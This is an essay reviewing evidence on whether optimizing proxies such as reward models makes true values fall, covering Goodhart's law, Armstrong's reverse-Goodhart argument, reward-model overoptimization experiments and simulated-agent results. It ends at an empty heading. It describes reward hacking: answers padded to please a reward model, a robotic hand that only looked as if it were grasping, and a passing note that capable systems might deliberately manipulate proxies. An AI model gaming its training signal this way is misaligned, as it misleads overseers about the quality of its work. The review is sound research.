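# Do proxies for human values diverge from them in only one direction? Evidence and explanations

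## Does a proxy always diverge for the worse?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and pursue in place of something they value but cannot easily measure. For example, test scores are a proxy for learning, and gross domestic product (GDP) is a proxy for how well a country's people live. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop being a reliable guide once people try to optimize it. In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that optimizing a proxy does not logically have to make the valued thing worse, although many writers read the law as a warning that it will if people optimize hard enough.

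*Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, retells a Soviet story about a shoe factory that planners graded on the number of shoes it produced. The count was a fair proxy for productivity until the grade depended on it. The factory then began making more and more tiny shoes that were no use to anyone.

Armstrong's letters make such cases easier to compare. U is the proxy, the quantity that people measure and maximise, which in the story is the number of shoes. V is the true value that U stands for, here something like the amount of footwear people can wear. The ordinary range is the set of circumstances in which people saw U and V agree, such as the years when the factory made shoes in normal sizes. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone tries to raise the proxy. A larger bonus for managers applies more pressure than a smaller one. When someone picks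 the candidate with the highest U from a pool, the size of the pool measures the pressure, so picking the best of 1,000 applies more pressure than picking the best of 10.

### What Goodhart's law states

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the original wording as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was talking about monetary policy. Central banks that wanted to control inflation had begun to target some measure of the money supply, and each country chose the measure that had so far tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned post on a central-banking blog,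 written in the first person as Goodhart, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, in effect, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Both wordings describe the relationship between U and V, but not which way V moves when that relationship fails. In some cases V hardly moves at all. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, as Steele observes in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999). A government that wanted slower population growth might therefore restrict the sale of rings. Couples would marry without them, or have children without marrying, and the correlation would collapse, as the law predicts. Births would stay roughly the same, so the policy would fail without making the outcome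 worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use a similarly neutral definition. For them a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it, and they distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise that separates proxy from goal, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests.
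- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values carries the world into a region where the relationship people had observed no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes, and the intervention itself changes or bypasses the path that connected the proxy to the goal, as when a teacher simply alters the grades.
- Adversarial: other agents with aims of their own exploit the proxy, as in the tale of colonial India where people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

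Only the regressional mechanism implies a direction, and it implies only that the goal V lags behind the proxy U. In the simplest model of the extremal mechanism, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant below some threshold and the proxy plus a different constant above it. Either constant can be the larger one. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example in which the goal exceeds the proxy: a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. They also describe a teacher who drills general test-taking skills and thereby weakens the correlation between two tests. They note that the result need not be worse than if the teacher had done nothing, although pushing further in the same way may backfire.

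Much of the recent literature on AI, by contrast, builds the direction of divergence into its definitions or derives it from assumptions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed training signals, follows earlier work by Skalse and colleagues in defining reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective. Under that definition, a divergence for the better cannot be reward hacking. But the survey also defines a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy reward, which can be positive or negative.

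*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that harmful divergence is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because any proxy will leave out features of what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy ends up below today's level of performance unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, though, some proxy exists that raises performance above today's level, so the same imperfect proxy can help or harm depending on the agent's capabilities.

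### Two claims that travel together

Armstrong's post *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximising U raises V by less than maximising V would. This is a tautology, since no strategy can raise V more than the one that raises it the most. It would hold even for an excellent proxy, such as one where maximising U raised V from 0 to 95 when the best attainable figure was 100.

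The other claim is that under strong maximisation of U, V starts to rise more slowly than U and in the end falls. Armstrong shows that this is no tautology by constructing a value for which it fails. Take any U and V that behave as the claim describes, and define a new value

V′ = 2U − V.

In the ordinary range U and V are equal, so V′ equals 2U − U, or U. The new value agrees with the proxy exactly as well as the old one did, and someone with data only from that range could not tell V′ from V. A small invented example shows what happens outside that range.

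| U (proxy) | V (a value that suffers) | V′ = 2U − V (a value that gains) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 |

Up to U = 2, all three columns match. When U goes from 2 to 3, V stays the same and V′ rises by 2. When U goes from 3 to 4, V falls by 1 and V′ rises by 3. At every point, V′ is as far above the proxy as V is below it. Every value that falls below a proxy therefore has a mirror image that rises above it by the same amount. Anyone who expects the true value to fall below the proxy must know something about it that is false of its mirror image.

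Armstrong also offers a more natural example than 2U − V, a quantity few people care about for its own sake. A utilitarian, someone who judges outcomes by the total or average welfare of everyone, might adopt the proxy "do the best for the worst off". This is a cautious version of the true value, and Armstrong argues that cautious proxies generally diverge from the true value in a favourable direction. Suppose U = 1 + ln V, which is close to V when V is near 1. Raising U to 2 then requires V to reach about 2.7, and raising U to 3 requires V to reach about 7.4.

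The logarithm works because U rises only if V does. The welfare of the worst-off person, however, can rise while the average falls. If four people have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 2, the average is 8.4. A policy that levels everyone to 5 raises the worst-off from 2 to 5 but lowers the average to 5. One commenter on the post expected a similar fall in average welfare as a policy gave its last bit of weight to the worst off. But the average can never be lower than the welfare of the worst-off person, so once that person's welfare passes 8.4, the average must be higher than it was at the start. The proxy in Armstrong's example is therefore safe under very strong pressure, but it can do harm before the pressure gets that strong.

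### The replies

Several commenters thought the construction was rigged, because V′ contains U by definition and so the two naturally rise together. In practice, people start with a value and then look for a proxy, knowing only that the one they choose has agreed with the value so far. On this reading, Goodhart's law is about the whole set of proxies someone might have picked that way, nearly all of which will fail outside the ordinary range. The pair of V′ and U is an exception that Armstrong obtained by choosing the value to suit the proxy.

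Another commenter made the same point using the example of a rifle. Let x be the number of inches by which a shot lands to the right of the bullseye, and let the score be V = −|x|. The sights are off by an inch, so better shooting brings the shots closer to x = 1, and the shooter in effect maximises U = 1 − |1 − x|. For shots that land left of the bullseye, U and V are equal. As the shots move from x = 0 to x = 1, U rises from 0 to 1 while V falls from 0 to −1. V′ rises from 0 to 3 over the same inch, but V′ describes a target that was placed to match where the misaligned rifle already pointed.

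Armstrong answered that the algebra is symmetric, since V also equals 2U − V′, and each value is as well defined as the other once U is given. A critic replied that "twice GDP minus human flourishing" is plainly a more complicated goal than human flourishing. Armstrong conceded only a little, because U is by assumption the easy part to define and including it adds almost no complexity.

The critics are right that the mirror image is a poor model of how people come by their proxies. Someone who really valued V′ would have searched for their own proxy and probably found a different one, with its own errors. But this doesn't explain why divergence would make V fall. If a randomly chosen proxy loses its connection with V, V can go up or down. The rifle example produces a loss because it also assumes that V has a nearby peak and the proxy overshoots it. A value that is still far from its peak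 can diverge from its proxy without falling.

A second line of reply tries to supply the direction from statistics. Two quantities picked at random should be uncorrelated unless there is some reason for them to go together, and having gone together in the ordinary range is not in itself such a reason. A powerful optimiser pushes U far outside that range. With nothing left to hold it up, V drifts back to its average. The commenter who proposed this sorted examples by whether a reason exists:

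- GDP and human flourishing have no guaranteed link at extreme values, so flourishing should eventually fall back.
- GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing" have an obvious link, because GDP appears in both.
- The mass of an object and its number of protons and neutrons go together by physical law, and the link would survive very strong pressure, up to the point where the optimiser made a black hole.
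- The welfare of the worst-off person and the average have a mathematical link, so the default does not settle the matter and someone has to look at the details.

This is the most useful of the replies because it explains why we should expect different things of V and V′ even though they fit the ordinary range equally well. It also supports a weaker prediction than the usual warning. Suppose that V averages 1 across all possible circumstances. In the table, V rose from 0 to 2 by the edge of the ordinary range, so a return to 1 would be a fall but would still leave V higher than where it began. Whether a return to the average leaves people worse off than they were at the start depends on how good their starting position was, which the statistical argument doesn't establish.

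The third objection is that "V rises faster than U" may only describe the numbers someone attached to outcomes. A person would take the same actions whether they maximised V, the logarithm of V or e to the power V, at least when outcomes are certain. Armstrong anticipated part of this and required U and V to share a scale in the ordinary range, but that only fixes how much a unit is worth where people have experience. Further out, the values of V′ in the table could change from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 to 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.8 without changing the ranking of outcomes. V′ would then lag behind the proxy instead of gaining on it.

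No such relabelling can remove the fall in V, because its last step goes from a better outcome to a worse one, and any scale that keeps the order of outcomes will show that. The objection therefore weakens claims that V lags behind and claims that it pulls ahead equally, since both are about rates, but not claims about rises and falls. It also matters less when V is measured in units that have their own meaning, such as deaths or years of life.

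The commenter who raised the problem of units still thought a reverse effect was possible, and gave the example V = X² + Y with the proxy U = X. While X is small, ignoring Y misses much of V. As X grows, X² outweighs Y and the proxy becomes a better guide. The commenter compared this to a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy, where skill at the expert strategy predicts overall skill weakly among novices but strongly among good players.

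Armstrong concluded that complexity cannot explain why people expect V to suffer, since V and V′ are about equally complex. The use of a proxy cannot explain it either, since the proxy is the same for both. The expectation must therefore come from something people know about human values in particular. He thought plausible explanations were easy to find but that the asymmetry still needed one, and that it might weaken under a different choice of underlying variables. One commenter simply called the asymmetry an observed fact.

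### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

People use "Goodhart" for several different results, and they often disagree about direction because they have different results in mind. The table lists four of these results and, for each, an invented example of how V changes as U rises from 0 to 4.

| Outcome | Meaning | V at U = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | V rises less than U does, or less than if someone had maximised V directly | 0, 1, 2, 2.5, 2.8 |
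| Decline from the peak | V first rises with U, then falls, but may stay above where it started | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Net loss | V ends below where it stood before anyone maximised the proxy | 0, 1, 2, 0, −2 |
| Reverse Goodhart | V rises faster than U, on a scale where the two agreed in the ordinary range | 0, 1, 2, 4, 7 |

Published definitions fall in different rows. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, counts it as a failure when the change in the target does not quite meet expectations and hindsight shows that another intervention would have been right. A shortfall alone can satisfy this definition. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* is stricter and does not count the regressional mechanism, which typically produces a shortfall, as Goodhart's law. The survey's definition of reward hacking requires V to fall, and the catastrophe result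 concerns a net loss. A shortfall is close to guaranteed and means little by itself, since a proxy that produces one may still have done a great deal of good. A decline would justify alarm, and a net loss would justify it most.

To find out which outcome occurs, someone has to measure both U and V. In many of the best-known examples, people measured only U, which rose, and had a general impression that things got worse. The measure of V should be independent of U, though because V is hard to measure, it will usually be just a better proxy. It should also account for what people gave up. One commenter imagined a student who needs only a B to graduate but gets an A. The student may still regret the extra hours of study.

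The evidence should also cover several levels of pressure, starting from none. Suppose the true value of the outcome goes from 0 to 1, 2, 2 and then 1 as pressure on the proxy increases. An observer who saw only the first and last values would report a modest gain, and one who saw only the last two would report harm. Both would miss that the proxy worked well up to a point and that stopping there would have been best. If the true value is still rising when the measurements end, that is also weak evidence that it would never fall.

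Finally, the cases should not have been selected because they went wrong. People retell the story of the tiny shoes because it is absurd, and they would not retell one about a factory where a higher count meant more good shoes. Evidence about direction is stronger when researchers chose the proxy and the measure of V before they knew the result, or when they examined every proxy of a given kind and reported the successes along with the failures.

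## Reward models that stand in for human preferences

AI developers want language models to write answers that people consider good, but having a person judge every answer would be slow and expensive. They therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the language model to get high scores from it. The reward model's score is the proxy U, and the quality of the answers as people would judge it is the true value V. Researchers can set the optimisation pressure and measure both U and a stand-in for V at each level, starting from none.

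### Training a reward model and optimising against it

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to produce summaries of posts on the website Reddit. They started from a language model that they had already trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. From there they took three steps:

1. They collected comparisons. Paid labelers looked at two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The dataset they released holds about 65,000 such choices.
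2. They trained the reward model. They took a copy of the language model, changed it to output a single number instead of text, and adjusted it so that the summary the labeler had picked tended to get the higher number.
3. They optimised the language model against that number.

If two summaries score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeler would pick the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

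There are two common ways to do the last step. The first, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the developer draws n answers, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no optimisation pressure.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small adjustments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes PPO as the standard algorithm for this purpose. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer that had become much more probable than it was under the original model. The penalty keeps the language model's answers close to the kind of text the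 reward model was trained to judge.

Researchers usually express the pressure as a KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far an optimised system's outputs have moved from the original system's. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The best of 10 answers is 1.4 nats from the original model and the best of 1,000 is 5.9 nats from it. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats.

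### The gold-model experiment

Measuring V at many levels of pressure would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a large, fixed reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

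They shifted the scores so that the unoptimised language model averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of one. A negative average would therefore mean that optimisation had lowered the score overall.

As the pressure increased, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

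- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how much the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains shrink. Both depend on the proxy and the method. An example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for easy arithmetic, shows how the best-of-n curve behaves.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
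| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 148 answers. Drawing 22,000 answers gives no more gain than drawing six, and drawing 24 million gives none. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

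Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately, so they were not just describing a fall they had already seen. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance and did not follow the trend.

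The researchers then varied the parts of the setup separately. Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to higher gold rewards. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since its gold reward started higher, but the reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both. The penalty for moving away from the original model did not help in this setup, because the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early.

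Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to have the same effect, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization pressure under both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy explains why V lags behind U, but ordinary random error cannot explain why V falls. Suppose the proxy's score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

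Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

extra points of gold reward, where Var is the variance. If the gold reward and the noise vary equally, each point of proxy score brings half a point of gold. The fraction may be small but it is never negative, so the gold reward would keep rising. Because it fell in the experiment, something else must have been going on, either noise of another kind, such as noise with rare but very large errors, or a different mechanism.

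Gao and colleagues mostly blame the extremal mechanism, in which strong optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then makes answers longer than is useful. In other experiments, the researchers saw optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

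If this is right, fresh comparisons should help, because they would train the reward model on the new kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the distance d into k equal rounds and retraining the reward model before each. If α and β stay the same from round to round, the reinforcement-learning formula gives an extra βd log k of gold reward.

Methods without a separate reward model have a similar problem. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, increasing the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They used language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9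 billion parameters, and seven settings for how far each could move from the original. They measured V as the share of new summaries that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, judged better than the ones in the dataset.

This share rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the researchers allowed the 6.9-billion-parameter models a large KL divergence, most did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models started to decline almost at once, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

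Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example in which a prompt has three possible answers. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. DPO's training objective then requires only that A and B be equally probable. A model that gives each of them 50% meets this requirement, and so does a model that always answers C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so training can move probability to answers that nobody has evaluated. The example explains why the outcome becomes unpredictable but not, by itself, why it gets worse, since C could be a good answer.

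### How many comparisons it takes

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with larger models to measure how the best attainable result depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers, which allowed best-of-n up to about 8 nats.

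For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold reward. This peak gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of log M. If the trend continued, developers who had gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need about 1.2 billion to gain the same amount again. The formula explained 99% of the variation among the smallest proxies, although plain log M did about as well. For the two larger sizes, with error-free labels, the square root of log M fitted better.

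The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a calculation that approximates reinforcement learning. They did not use human raters or train a language model by reinforcement learning.

Aouad and colleagues also derived the slow growth from theory. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and provide no data on the rest. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 2M random answers is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. In this theory, the highest attainable gain levels off because extra optimisation cannot raise it beyond what the data support.

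Their proof also uses an ideal proxy that never produces a decline. It scores each answer at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. However answers are chosen, their expected gold reward then equals their expected proxy score, so selecting more strongly for a high proxy score cannot lower the expected gold reward. A decline therefore requires a proxy that, on average, overrates the answers selected under strong pressure. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment evidently had this fault.

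The scaling law describes the height of the peak but not what happens after it. Aouad and colleagues write in general terms that performance after the peak "can plateau or degrade". They located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer with only the proxy would not have.

### The gold model is also a proxy

A gold model only stands in for human judgment, so its reward may fall without the loss of anything people care about. Gao and colleagues illustrate this problem with a sample in which they asked the language model, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy to select the answer.

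| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
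| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole slightly higher. The strongest pressure gave the best result by the gold reward, but anyone who knows the riddle would say that ten answers were enough and the other 29,990 made the result worse. The gold reward also goes up and down several times on this question, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

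Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. Human labels can also differ from what people want, since a labeler can pick an answer that only looks right. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Chatbots trained on user approval raise the same problem on a larger scale.

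The objection leaves the direction open, however, because errors in the gold model could make a harmless change look like a decline or hide a real decline. The best way to find out is to ask people, as Stiennon and colleagues did two years before the gold-model experiment. They optimised a series of language models against an early version of their reward model, with penalties ranging from strong to weak, and had labelers compare the results with the human-written summaries. With light optimisation, the summaries improved. With heavier optimisation, the labelers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

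Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older measure that scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a human-written one. When they used best-of-n to select from up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with their reward models. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the original models, but only about 50%, or chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

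The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters was also less accurate on the newer comparisons, agreeing with labelers on 62% of them, down from 70%. But the labelers' agreement with each other fell too, from 71% to 60%, so the model still matched a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would.

Ratings from gold models, GPT-4 and paid labelers all rose and then fell. These measures are not fully independent, because AI developers train models like the first two partly on human preferences, but the labelers' judgments don't depend on either model. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact size of the decline in the gold-model experiments, but it gives little reason to doubt that a decline occurred.

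### How far the true value falls

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, moderate optimisation produced large gains. Labelers preferred the optimised 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate. Further optimisation would have to erase gains like this before the result was worse than not optimising at all.

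Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas imply that this eventually happens, because each curve crosses zero and keeps falling without limit. In the worked example, the curve crosses zero at 16 nats, whereas their longest best-of-n run reached about 10. The crossing would come sooner for a proxy with a larger β relative to α. The researchers advise caution in extrapolating, because more capable systems might deliberately manipulate the proxy and break the trend.

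Stiennon and colleagues come closer to showing a net loss with human judges. They describe summaries from their most heavily optimised model, 250 nats from the original, as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, though still faithful to the rough gist of the post. These summaries may well be worse than the original model's, but the researchers do not say so, and compare them instead with human-written summaries.

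These experiments therefore support a decline in V from its peak, except in the largest IPO model. The case for a net loss depends on extrapolated curves and on the description of those summaries. A developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the benefit, but has to measure V in some other way to find it, because the proxy's score keeps rising after V begins to fall.

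## Simulated agents whose true reward is known

In a small simulated world, researchers can write the true value V into the program and calculate it exactly at every stage of training, so they don't need labelers or a gold model. They can also generate thousands of proxies, which gives some idea of how often proxies fail when the cases aren't hand-picked.

The usual model of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, such as the squares of a board, and a set of actions that an agent can take in each state. After an action, the agent moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward an agent earns on average by following it. Later rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor for each step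 of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

Researchers define two reward functions for the same simulated environment, a proxy, U, and the true reward, V. They train the agent on U and calculate its return under V.

### How often the true reward drops

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which they published in its final form in 2024, ran this test on four kinds of world:

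- Gridworld: a square board between 2 and 14 squares wide. The agent moves in four directions or waits, and two opposite corners end the run.
- Cliff: a similar board with a cliff along its bottom edge. An agent that moves next to the cliff has a 50% chance of falling off.
- RandomMDP: a world of 2 to 512 states with random transition probabilities.
- TreeMDP: a branching tree. Half of the final branches end the run and the other half send the agent back to the start.

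In most of these worlds, states that ended the run had a random reward between 0 and 1, and all other states had a random reward between −1 and 0. The reward for falling off the cliff could be as low as −5. On some boards, the squares along one random path between the corners had a reward of 0.

For each world, the researchers drew two reward functions in this way and set a random share of the values to zero. One function served as the true reward. They blended the two in ten different proportions to make proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to close to the other function.

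The researchers measured the distance between a proxy and the true reward as an angle. A reward function is a list of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. They first removed differences that don't affect how policies rank, so an angle of zero means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 90° means they are unrelated.

They also varied the optimisation pressure in two ways. In one, the agent received a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the pressure increased as the bonus shrank. In the other, the agent chose better actions with higher probability, and the pressure increased as this preference grew stronger. With no pressure the agent acted at random, and with full pressure it followed the best policy for the proxy.

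Finally, they rescaled the true return so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The drop was the highest true return at any level of pressure minus the true return at full pressure. They counted a result as a Goodhart drop if this difference was above zero.

In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true return was lower at full pressure than at some lower pressure the researchers tried.

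This share is the nearest thing to a base rate for Goodhart's law, but it depends on the conditions. It includes every decline from the peak, however small, and not only net losses. Small declines were far more common than large ones, and in follow-up tests on random worlds, the average drop was at most about 3% of the distance between the worst policy and the best. The share would also be lower if more of the proxies were close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "pervasive" in one heading, but their summary of the figure, "common (albeit not universal)", describes it better.

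In the follow-up tests, more distant proxies led to larger drops, and closer proxies reached their peak later. Agents that gave less weight to the future had smaller drops. The number of states made no clear difference. The angle between the two rewards explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, so most of it depended on other details of the world and the rewards.

### How training turns against the true reward

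Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry, in four steps:

1. Describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies work as coordinates, so every policy is a point in space.
2. To find a policy's return, multiply each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and add up the results. The return therefore rises at a steady rate as the point moves in the direction of the reward function's arrow.
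3. The points that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, like a cut gem but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.
4. Training moves the point in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope this is the direction of the proxy's own arrow, and V rises as well, provided that the angle between the two arrows is less than 90°. When the point meets a face it can go no further that way, so it slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy most. V may rise or fall along this new path.

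The last step assumes that training roughly follows the steepest route, which the researchers expect of most algorithms.

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose an agent can achieve any point (x, y) in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the proxy is U = y. The agent starts at (1, 1). Training moves it straight up until it meets the sloping side at (1, 3), then along that side to the corner at (0, 4). The table gives the proxy and three possible true values along this route.

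| Quantity | Angle from U | At (1, 1) | At (1, 3) | At (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = y | 0° | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| V = y + 2x | 63° | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| W = y + x/2 | 27° | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| V′ = 2U − V = y − 2x | 63° | −1 | 1 | 4 |

All four quantities rise by 2 on the way up, so someone who watched only this part of the route couldn't tell them apart. Along the sloping side, U rises by 1 while V falls by 1, because the agent has to give up x to get more y.

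W keeps rising along the same side because it is closer to the proxy, U. A true reward can fall along a side only if its angle from U is larger than the angle between U and a line perpendicular to that side. For the sloping side, that angle is 45°, so V can fall at 63° but W, at 27°, cannot. The smaller the angle between the true reward and the proxy, the fewer faces there are along which training could lower the true reward, so drops are rarer.

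The same reasoning explains why stronger pressure makes a drop more likely. Each time the path meets another face, it turns further from the proxy's direction, and the proxy rises less per unit of distance. Later faces are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so even a true value at a fairly small angle to the proxy can start to fall.

In the example, V declines from its peak but still ends above its starting level. If the agent had started at (2, 1), it would have met the sloping side at (2, 2), and V would have risen from 5 to 6 and then fallen to 4, a net loss. The proxy, the true value and the final corner are the same in both cases, but the second agent had more x to lose when it started.

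V′, Armstrong's mirror image of V, lies at the same angle from the proxy but on the other side, and it gains 3 along the slope where V loses 1. A large angle is therefore necessary for a fall but does not guarantee one. The average of a value and its mirror image is the proxy, so at most one of the two can fall on any stretch where the proxy rises. If true values were equally likely to lie on either side of the proxy, no more than half of them could fall on such a stretch. The geometry explains how a fall can happen but gives no reason to expect one in most cases, which fits with the 19.3%.

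### Stopping before the drop

This account also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The developer watches how much the proxy gains per unit of distance and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate in open space. Karwowski and colleagues prove that beyond this point, at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy would be falling.

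In the triangle, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way up. Along the slope it gains 1 over a distance of 1.41, or 0.71 per unit. If θ is 63°, the threshold is 0.89, so the developer stops at (1, 3), where V peaks. If θ is 27°, the threshold is 0.45, and training can safely continue to the corner.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. This happened because the rule protects against the worst possible true reward, while most of the other possibilities would have continued to rise. A developer whose true value was V′ would also stop at (1, 3), with a value of 1 instead of the 4 available at the corner. The researchers therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The method also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, which a developer can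 get only by knowing something about the true reward.

### Worlds with no harmful solution

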